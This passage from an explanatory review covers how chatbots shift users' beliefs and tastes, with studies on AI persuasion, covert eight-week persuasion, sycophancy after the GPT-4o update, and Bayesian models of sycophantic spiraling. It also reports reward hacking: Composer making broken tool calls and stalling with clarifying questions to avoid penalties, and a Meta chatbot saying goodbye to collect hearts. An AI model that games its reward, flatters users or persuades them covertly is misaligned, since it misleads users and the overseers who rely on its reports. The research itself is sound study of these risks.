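Other studies on very different subjects found changes in the same direction. In experiments described in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), a language model argued for the opposite of whatever people had said on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people moved toward the opposing view. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that chatbot conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four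 points out of 100. The effect was particularly large among voters who supported the opposing candidate, such as Trump supporters hearing the case for Harris. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used the switch dilemma, a moral problem about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. After reading a model's counter-argument, 23% of younger and 39% of older adults reversed their judgement, though the difference between the age groups could be due to chance.

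Two experiments tested the prediction that an item and its opposite have the same effect by having a language model argue in both directions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were each uncertain about a conspiracy theory. A single conversation substantially raised belief in the theory when the model argued for it and substantially lowered belief when the model argued against it. Biased assimilation predicts almost no change in these people, because their affinity is close to zero. With a step size of 0.1, someone who starts at 0.02 reaches 0.05 after ten exposures.

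The other experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, had 1,968 people talk with GPT-4. The model tried to strengthen a view the person had stated on an issue such as housing or immigration, tried to weaken it, or talked about something else. Attempts to weaken a view lowered people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen a view had no detectable effect. Biased assimilation wrongly predicts more confidence in both cases. The belief account easily explains the weakening, and it can also explain the lack of strengthening if people had already heard most of the arguments for their own side.

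This agrees with older research that didn't involve chatbots. *Confronting Core Issues* cites Wood and Porter, who examined more than 50 political claims and found that factual corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever party the claims suited.

These results rule out backfire as a general law, but an average of +13.9 points could still include a minority who moved the other way. The belief account also allows for backfire. Suppose a man thinks companies advertise a product's safety mainly when it has a safety problem. If he considers such an advert twice as likely for a dangerous product as for a safe one, its likelihood ratio in favour of safety is one half, and his belief that the product is safe falls from 50% to 33%. *Change my view* describes how people who revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule can see the same evidence and move further apart if they disagree about the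 background assumptions they use to interpret it. In 3,051 debates on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, changes of mind were more common with concession and empathy and less common with direct challenge. Bayesian models of agreeable chatbots examine how even careful updating can lead people astray if the chatbot selects evidence to suit them.

One result looks like half of biased assimilation. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes a study in which people read AI-written summaries of historical events, some with a conservative slant. The slanted summaries shifted opinions in a conservative direction, mainly among readers who already leaned conservative. Liberals and moderates moved little. Readers inclined to like the content moved closer to it, as the rule predicts, but the article doesn't report that those inclined to dislike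 it moved away. It may matter that a summary makes no open argument, so readers have no case to weigh and fall back on whether it fits what they already think.

### What makes an argument work

If arguments work by changing beliefs, those with more relevant information should persuade more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In conversations averaging seven turns and nine minutes, the software gave the model one of eight strategies at random, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values and a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction moved people by 8.34 points. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, at 10.60 points, while moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional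 checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Personalisation mattered much less. In one version, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the person's starting score and their written explanation of it. In others, they also used details such as age, gender and party in training. Personalisation added 0.43 points across all versions, and no more than one point in any of them. This is hard to reconcile with biased assimilation, under which the starting score would be the most valuable thing a persuader could know. The model would have to win over an opponent with intermediate content that the opponent already likes, but in these experiments arguing the case directly worked. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring the message to the person added little to a single generic message. The value of conversation itself remains in dispute, because Argyle and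 colleagues found little benefit from interaction, whereas in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word text.

Addressing a person's own reasons appears to matter more than demographic tailoring. *When Information Affects Attitudes* used language models to ask people about a deeply held attitude and the belief central to it. Some then read a factual argument against that central belief. Others read one against a related belief they had not mentioned, and a comparison group read something irrelevant. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effect was still there a week later. Arguments against the central belief changed the attitude more, and for longer. Similarly, correcting Ana about trainee salaries can change her mind about teaching only if salary is what holds her back.

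People are far from ideal reasoners, though. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to replies as short and slow as a debater's. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models became no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and counting only the accurate claims predicted it less well. People could barely tell when a partner was making things up. A person who believes a false claim still changes their mind through a belief, so the same mechanism applies. But the change depends on the likelihood ratio the person assigns, which a confident fabrication can raise as easily as a true report. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might also take a large number of claims as a crude sign that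 the case is strong, without weighing each one.

Tomaino's experiments point to another departure from ideal reasoning. All of the participants talked with a language model, but the researchers told some that their partner was another person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. When asked why, many said that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. If people responded only to evidence, the same argument would carry the same weight from either partner, unless they considered the AI better informed. People seem to protect themselves against bad arguments partly by composing replies, which they do less with an AI.

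### One conversation and eight weeks

Exposure rules depend on repetition, so a fair comparison needs repeated contact. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

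Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the one open conversation, which moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. There was no sign that the covert argument caused the growing opposition that biased assimilation predicts when people repeatedly see content they dislike. Its small nudges also did not build up into a large change, as mere exposure would suggest they should.

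The experiment provides less evidence about repetition than its length suggests, because the chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject. Someone who discussed economic policy twice in eight weeks had only two exposures. Velez and colleagues similarly conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also considers attention the limiting factor, since researchers pay participants to have the conversation. A music feed doesn't have this limit, because its users come for the songs and hear dozens at a sitting.

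The effects of a single conversation also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from their later experiments, a median of ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A separate experiment asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence, but neither effect was detectable when people got a new bonus about four and a half months later.

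Neither account predicts this fading. An ideal Bayesian keeps a belief until new evidence arrives, and biased assimilation leaves tastes unchanged until the next item. Hedonic adaptation's pull toward a baseline comes closer, but a pull of constant strength would be wrong. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, whereas about a seventh of the models' effect did. The two figures come from different experiments with different models, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the lasting part is also evidence that participants weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

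It is harder to establish whether a lasting change is one of belief or of taste. One test is to remove the reason for a preference and see whether the preference disappears too. Costello and colleagues did something like this when they corrected the claims that had raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the corrections reversed the effect. Most other studies measured only agreement with a position, which could rise through a change in either belief or taste.

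### Where no argument is made

Much of what an assistant shows its users makes no claim, so it has no likelihood ratio. For example, a reply may be chatty or terse, use numbered steps or prose, or open with a compliment. A user who reads thousands of replies in one style gets the kind of repeated exposure that recommender models describe, with no argument to accept or reject.

Mere exposure predicts that the style will come to feel normal and then preferable, even to users who disliked it at first. It should work best on features that people do not notice, since the effect shrank so much when the product pictures drew attention to how strange they were. Biased assimilation predicts that users who mildly liked the chatty tone will grow fond of it and the rest will come to hate it. Hedonic adaptation predicts that users will enjoy compliments less as they get used to them. Operant conditioning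 suits habits of use. If Ana asks the assistant to draft a letter and the result is better than she expected, she is more likely to ask again, but this effect fades as she comes to expect good drafts.

Style can carry evidence, because a confident tone can make an answer seem better founded. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) studies how an answer's tone of confidence and level of detail affect what users believe. It measures separately whether people abandon their position and whether they only become more or less sure of it. To isolate the effect of exposure, an experimenter would have to vary features such as layout or friendliness that give little evidence of whether the answer is right.

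The step size for such features is unknown, and it strongly affects the predictions. At 0.1, a user's affinity for a style would rise from 0.30 to 0.90 after 20 replies, which a heavy user reads in a morning, and nobody's taste in prose changes that fast. At 0.001, the same change would take about 1,900 replies, or roughly six months at ten a day, so an experiment lasting a few weeks would detect little of it even if the rule were correct.

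## Where the feedback loop closes when the model is trained offline

Most developers train assistants offline, using only data gathered beforehand, so an assistant's weights stay frozen while people use it. The assistant may change Ana's preferences, but the other half of the feedback loop in the recommender papers, in which her new preferences change the assistant, seems to be missing.

But the recommender models do not need changing weights either. In Ana's film example, only her preference vector changed, while the film vectors and the policy stayed fixed. An assistant's weights correspond to the fixed part of the recommender, and its input (the conversation so far and any saved notes) corresponds to Ana's vector. A feedback loop can therefore run through the input while the weights stay fixed. A slower loop runs through the weights whenever a company trains a new version on what users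 did with the old one.

| Loop | What carries the signal | Delay | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context loop | The text of the conversation | Seconds to minutes | One user, until the conversation ends |
| Memory loop | Notes or summaries from past conversations | Until the next conversation | One user, until the notes change |
| Retraining loop | New weights, trained on logged chats and reactions | Five hours to several months | Everyone who uses the new version |

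### Within one conversation

In the context loop, each reply becomes part of the text the model reads before writing the next one. By the tenth turn, that text includes the model's nine earlier replies and Ana's reactions to them.

Her reactions also give the model more information than a skipped song gives the feed, because she can say what was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, the user retried an earlier request and added detail or criticism. After the fifth turn, that share was 83%. Only about 1% of all messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

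In a conversation, both the user's and the assistant's positions can change. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between opposing statements about 30 risky requests and 30 moral dilemmas. Each model then debated the question with a model from another family for ten rounds and answered it again. In a second set-up, the other model used a persuasion technique, such as supplying relevant facts. The team also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool amounts to taking a side, as choosing a vegan restaurant does in a debate about eating meat.

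| Model | Answers changed after debate | Answers changed after persuasion with facts | Actions changed after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's answers were much steadier than GPT-5's, but the two models' actions changed about equally often. In tests at different conversation lengths, their answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

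Text can have this effect even when no one is arguing with the model. After reading long political works, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on 51 political questions, the most of any model tested. Geng and colleagues then replaced the sentences most relevant to each question with a placeholder, up to 200 sentences at a time. On a subset of conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted 90% of its answers after reading the original texts and 83–90% after reading the edited ones. The general slant of the text therefore seems to have mattered more than any particular fact in it. If long chats work the same way, a user's outlook could affect an assistant's answers on subjects they have never discussed.

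Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after researching political topics on the web, so chance probably explains little, at least on those questions. The changes are also not always for the worse, since Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the risky requests, and its refusals tended to persuade the other model that a request was harmful.

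The numbers probably overstate how much a typical user's assistant changes. The opponent was a language model told to win the argument, and it had ten rounds, while the average WildChat conversation lasts 2.54 turns. Geng and colleagues also measured the change immediately afterwards, so they do not know how long it lasts or whether later conversation reverses it.

The feedback loop changes when the assistant's position can move too. Suppose Ana's enthusiasm for retraining is 80 out of 100, and the assistant's replies reflect an assessment of 40. With each turn, Ana moves 5% of the way toward the assistant's position and the assistant moves 15% of the way toward hers. The gap shrinks by a fifth each turn, from 40 points to about 4 after ten turns, leaving Ana at 71 and the assistant at 67. If the assistant had stayed at 40, Ana would have ended at 64. The assistant influences her less when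 it moves, by 9 points instead of 16, but it ends up nearly agreeing with her. A recommender model with fixed item vectors cannot represent the assistant's shift.

### From one conversation to the next

The memory loop starts when the software summarizes a finished chat in a note. When Ana returns, perhaps weeks later, the note affects the replies, and the software writes another note based on her reaction to them.

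Memory holds less information than the transcript but lasts longer, and summarizing the conversation can introduce errors that also last. If Ana says that she sometimes daydreams about teaching and the software records that she plans to become a teacher, each later conversation starts from a firmer plan than she had. If she goes along with replies that assume the plan, her agreement becomes stronger evidence for it in the next summary. She can break the loop by correcting the note, if she reads it.

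Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate the user more than the evidence warrants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly.

How strongly notes affect replies also depends on how the company trained the weights. Jin and colleagues wrote a short summary of each user's preferences from past chats and added it to the model's input. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the new replies or ChatGPT's original ones suited the user better. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, adding the summary raised the share of wins from 38.2% to 39.8%. After the model was trained on rewrites guided by users' feedback, with the summaries included, adding the summary raised the share from 54.6% to 62.5%. So if two assistants both have frozen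 weights, identical notes about Ana could still change one's replies far more than the other's.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

The retraining loop is slower because a company has to collect chats, train a new version and test it before users can react to it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one such loop at Meta, for the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and companionship. Starting from Llama 3.1, the team made 15 versions in about 15 months, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

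After the launch, each round began with users' chats with the current version. Software removed chats that failed privacy and safety checks and drew a varied sample from the rest. Annotators read the sampled chats and marked which of two possible replies was more engaging. The team trained reward models on these judgements and used those models to train the next version. They then ran a seven-day A/B test, in which one randomly chosen group of users got the new version and another kept the old one. Each group usually made up about 10% of traffic.

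The tests measured breadth, which is how regularly users engaged during the week, and depth, which is the total engagement of those who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Since the team compared each version with the one already in use, successive gains could add up. Total engagement rose over the period, although Nie and colleagues caution that the new versions do not account for all of the growth.

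Here the company had made engagement a goal of training. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training favours those that score well, still scored one reply at a time. But the company chose which version to release based on a week of user behaviour, so this selection could favour effects on users that take several days to appear.

Version 12 was the exception. In the A/B test, its breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues used two reward models, one based on conversations from ordinary users and one on conversations with staff and contractors. For each, they calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the new version's reply scored higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%, but version 12 won 70.7% of the time on the user-based model and only 43.7% on the internal one. Nie and colleagues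 conclude that training had pushed the model toward replies that the user-based reward model overrated. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. The team now keeps win rates below 65%, and engagement rose again with the next versions, but a limit based on so few versions is only a rule of thumb.

The loop also depends on recent data. In one test, the team trained the same starting model on conversations with the latest version and, separately, on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotations up to 23 September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its own latest batch, but only 57.2% of those in a batch dated 18 October, where guessing would give 50%. These results suggest that a new version learns most from how people talk to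 the version just before it. They do not prove that the chatbot had changed users' tastes, since the product and the mix of conversations were changing too.

A model's habits can pass from one version to the next even when nobody rewards them. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the logged conversations used as prompts, because models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. An earlier version's replies can therefore influence a later version through the chat logs, whether or not users liked those replies. Recommenders have no close equivalent, because showing a film more often does not change the film.

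### What hearts and thumbs reward

Engagement data can come from users as well as paid annotators. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these predictions largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model. The team still did not use them in reinforcement learning, for reasons that apply to any assistant that collects such reactions.

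Users often gave a thumbs-up to the assistant's final answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative clicks differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could score well by recognising the activity without judging the reply. Clicks also reflected how the earlier conversation had gone. Nie and colleagues therefore used click predictions only in an earlier stage, to help choose which candidate replies to include as training examples, which made the clicks' influence on the model less direct.

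Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took the riskier approach with another Meta chatbot, Meta AI. They trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with this reward weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

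| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The training had picked up on goodbyes, as the "bye" column shows. People often give a heart to end a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. Training on hearts then led the chatbot to say goodbye to users who had not finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

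Users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who arrive enthusiastic may both give more hearts and stay longer. Across ten versions that the team had not trained on hearts, the heart-based reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in users' heart reactions. But Han and colleagues warn that the score mainly captures a positive tone. A signal can thus predict clicks very well across existing versions and still be misleading once a model is trained to maximize it.

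### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tried something similar on a much larger scale in April 2025. Its update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

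Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

Before the release, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, and the users in it seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. An A/B test is good at catching a version that people use less, like Meta's version 12, but it can't catch one whose flaw is that people like it too much, because the same preference for agreement that distorts the training signal also raises the test score.

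In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to offer more personalisation, since one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Personalisation would reduce the need for a single compromise, but it would also give each user's preferences more influence over what they see. Whether long-term satisfaction is a safer target depends on whether an assistant can raise it by changing users, a possibility researchers have studied in simulations.

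### New weights every five hours

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every two to three months. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened the interval between updates to hours. An earlier Cursor post describes online training for its autocomplete model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

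*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, the company's coding agent. The team collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. If the new version passes a set of automatic tests, the team releases it. A full round takes about five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%.

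Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and the team originally discarded any example where it called a tool incorrectly. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The questions were sometimes useful, but the share of replies with edits fell steeply, and the team changed the reward after noticing the drop.

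Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, since real users want working code and complain when they don't get it. That argument is stronger for code than for advice, because a programmer usually finds out within hours or days whether an edit works, while Ana may take years to find out whether she should have become a teacher. Even with code, the Cursor team noticed the second trick because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, so they would have been less likely to notice a habit that pleased users and left their usual measurements unchanged.

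These two failures also differ in direction from the Meta chatbot's. Thumbs-up data penalised clarifying questions, while Composer's reward encouraged too many of them. Training on user reactions can push assistants toward different behaviours, so predicting the drift requires knowing which reactions count and how the company scores a missing one.

### One user among millions

However fast it is, retraining normally produces one set of weights for all users, whereas a recommender keeps a separate vector for each person.

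Suppose a million people contribute equally to the training data, and the new version's style matches the average of what they want. If only Ana's taste for chatty replies grows, by one point on some scale, the average moves by a millionth of a point, and the new assistant is effectively no chattier with her than before. If everyone's taste grows by a tenth of a point, the average also moves by a tenth of a point, and everyone gets a chattier assistant, including people who dislike it. Pooled retraining therefore changes the assistant noticeably only when many people's tastes drift in the same direction.

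In practice, people do not contribute equally. In Han and colleagues' study, users left heart reactions on one reply in a thousand, and these clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations. Someone who uses Meta AI only for recipes and never clicks a heart still gets the more cheerful tone that those reactions produced. Meta's character team reduces this kind of imbalance by allowing no single character to supply more than 3% of sampled conversations, but any sampling rule gives some users more influence than others.

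Training can still serve individuals if the model receives information that distinguishes them. Jin and colleagues generated 64 candidate replies to each logged request. A reward model scored the replies using a summary of that user's preferences, and the best and worst became a training pair. When compared with ChatGPT's original replies on personalisation, the resulting model won 61.0% of comparisons, while a model trained with rewards that ignored the user won 52.7%. In a related experiment, training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. The shared weights seem to learn the general skill of serving a person who fits a given description, and training on a wider variety of people helps with this.

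With this method, changes in Ana's preferences affect the assistant's replies through her summary, which the system can update without retraining. Training strengthens the memory loop but need not carry information about her specifically. Jin and colleagues used fixed data, though they expect large gains from running the method continuously with real users.

A company could also give each person their own weights. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights while people use it. A second model reads each new user message and judges whether the previous reply worked. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model turns the correction into a hint for training. The system trains after every 16 samples.

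The test used three simulated users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. The test measured how many sessions the agent needed before it reliably met a user's preference without a reminder.

| Method | One agent per user | One agent for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Live weight updates | 15.0 sessions | 10.3 sessions |
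| Mem0 (memory system) | 15.1 sessions | 14.5 sessions |
| Cognee (memory system) | 15.1 sessions | 14.9 sessions |

When each user had their own agent, an assistant with frozen weights and good saved notes adapted to these simple preferences as quickly as one whose weights kept updating. Weight updates had an advantage only when the three users shared an agent, although dilution would predict the opposite. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the three goals were related. The users also had different tasks, so the agent could tell from the request which style to use. If two teachers had sent the same request but wanted opposite tones, the shared weights alone could not have satisfied both.

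Giving each user personal weights would make the assistant more like a recommender, with a much larger user state that nobody can easily read. A user can open a memory note and delete a mistake, but cannot find a mistake by inspecting billions of weights. Cursor is exploring an intermediate version, with Composer tailored to particular organisations. A change in one programmer's habits would affect a model tailored to a firm of 50 programmers far more than it affects a model shared by all of Cursor's users.

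Freezing the weights therefore doesn't prevent the context loop or the memory loop, since neither needs the weights to change. GPT-5 changed more than half its answers after the debate, though its weights stayed the same. Freezing stops the retraining loop only until the company releases a new model trained on users' reactions. It does make the loops easier to study, because researchers can test the same model that people use. But a test that asks single questions in fresh conversations would miss the effects of accumulated text.

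## Agreement with the user as an amplifying loop

A recommender amplifies a user's tastes when the user drifts toward what it shows and it adjusts what it shows to match the user's tastes. An assistant that tends to agree with people also adjusts to them, so sycophancy might create the same loop even without a list of tastes or a catalogue of items.

### What amplification needs in a recommender

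The system that Kalimeris and colleagues describe estimates the user's preference vector and converts each affinity into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. An affinity of 0 gives 50% and an affinity of 0.5 gives 62%. The user's real chance of liking an item is higher than predicted when the affinity is positive and lower when it is negative. A user whose sensitivity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 likes the 62% item 79% of the time. For an item with an affinity of −0.5, the predicted chance is 38% and the real one is 21%. When the system gets more likes than it predicted, it raises its estimate, and the user's real chance of liking the item again exceeds the prediction.

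Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the estimated vector grows longer in every round if the user starts with some leaning, however small, and the items together vary along every quality the system tracks. A longer vector generally means stronger likes and dislikes. With such items, the vector stays the same only if the user has no tastes at all. The paper also states a stronger result, that the affinity for every item grows, but its proof works only if the catalogue has exactly as many items as the vector has numbers.

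In this model, nothing counteracts the drift in a user's tastes. The drift weakens once a taste is strong but never reverses, so any sensitivity above zero is enough to amplify a taste.

The team also tried to weaken such a loop on Facebook. They picked people for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown in a week probably contained borderline nudity. For 37,000 of them, the system cut the scores of those videos to a tenth, while a comparison group of the same size saw no change. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material. Their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, even though the system was following their reactions less closely.

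### A user who reasons perfectly and a bot that agrees

The recommender model simply assumes that users drift. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, derive the drift from ideal reasoning. Their user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

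1. The user voices a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and voices doubt the other 30%.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π (pi), the bot reports whichever claim best supports the view she has just voiced, and invents one if neither fact does. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
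4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

A reported fact multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the user starts at 50%, she needs at least 12 more confirmations than contradictions of an answer for her belief in it to pass 99%. Twelve more bring the odds to 130 to 1.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial bot this almost never happened. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1. At π = 1, the bot's replies contain no information about the world, and the user's first few remarks decide the outcome.

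The loop arises in the first step, because the reply depends on the user's current belief. If she believes the true answer with probability p, the next reply supports it with probability 0.6 × (1 − π) + π × p. When π is 0.5, a user at 50% gets replies that favour the truth 55% of the time, so on average she learns. If unlucky early replies lower her belief to 20%, only 40% of replies favour the truth. Whenever her belief is below 40%, the typical reply pushes her further from the truth.

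The same formula gives the turning point for other values of π. Solving the model for conversations of unlimited length also gives the share of users who ever become 99% sure of the false answer. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers that share, except at π = 1.

| How often the bot flatters (π) | Belief in the truth below which replies push away from it | Users who become sure of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
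| 0 | none | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | none | 3% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

A turning point exists only if π is above one sixth. Below that, a user becomes certain of something false only through a run of bad luck, and further conversation tends to correct the error. The threshold of one sixth assumes that facts favour the truth 60% of the time. If they did so only 55% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 9%, so an agreeable assistant is more dangerous on questions where honest evidence is weak.

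Some of this harm comes from false information alone. To separate that effect from the effect of agreement, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that invents random claims regardless of the user's view. This bot also led some users to false certainty, but significantly fewer than the agreeing bot did at every level of π above zero. The agreeing bot's extra cases come from following the user's view.

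### Truthful bots and suspicious users

Preventing the bot from inventing claims weakens the loop but does not stop it. Chandra and colleagues gave one version of the bot only true facts to choose from, and it still picked the one that agreed most with the user. With two facts available, at least one favours the false answer 64% of the time. If the bot always picks the most agreeable fact, about 15% of users become sure of the false answer in conversations of unlimited length, compared with 50% when the bot can lie.

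A second remedy is to warn the user. She then knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often, so she estimates π from its replies as she learns about vaccines. False certainty became much rarer at every π. It was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined from 0.6 upward because heavy flattery is easy to notice. A user who notices it keeps her belief near 50%, so she avoids delusion but learns almost nothing.

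If a user suspects the bot of agreeing automatically, its confirmations become weaker evidence but its contradictions do not. Suppose Ana believes that the bot agrees automatically half the time. When it confirms her view, the likelihood ratio is only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, about 1.14, because the bot would often have agreed anyway. When it contradicts her, the ratio is still 1.5, since automatic agreement cannot produce a contradiction. She would need 35 confirmations in a row to go from 50% to 99%, and a single contradiction would cancel about three of them.

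The two remedies work less well together than one might hope. The truthful but selective bot misled a suspicious user more than the bot that invented claims did, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery. Real users may also fail to act on their suspicions. Chandra and colleagues mention two men with delusions documented in newspapers who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

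### Certainty without information

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies a milder kind of agreement. Its bot assumes the user's current guess is true and produces an example that would be typical if it were, rather than looking for the most flattering evidence.

Suppose Ana, a lawyer, is 60% sure that she would be happier teaching. If teaching suits lawyers like her, 60% of the stories she hears from people who switched will be happy, and if it does not, 40% will be. With probability 0.6, she says that teaching would suit her, and the bot then tells a happy story with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4, she says that it would not, and the bot then tells a happy story with probability 0.4. Overall, she hears a happy story 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time.

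A happy story raises her belief to 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 69%. An unhappy one lowers it to 50%. Her average belief after the conversation is 0.52 × 69% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, the same as before. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any number of hypotheses and rounds.

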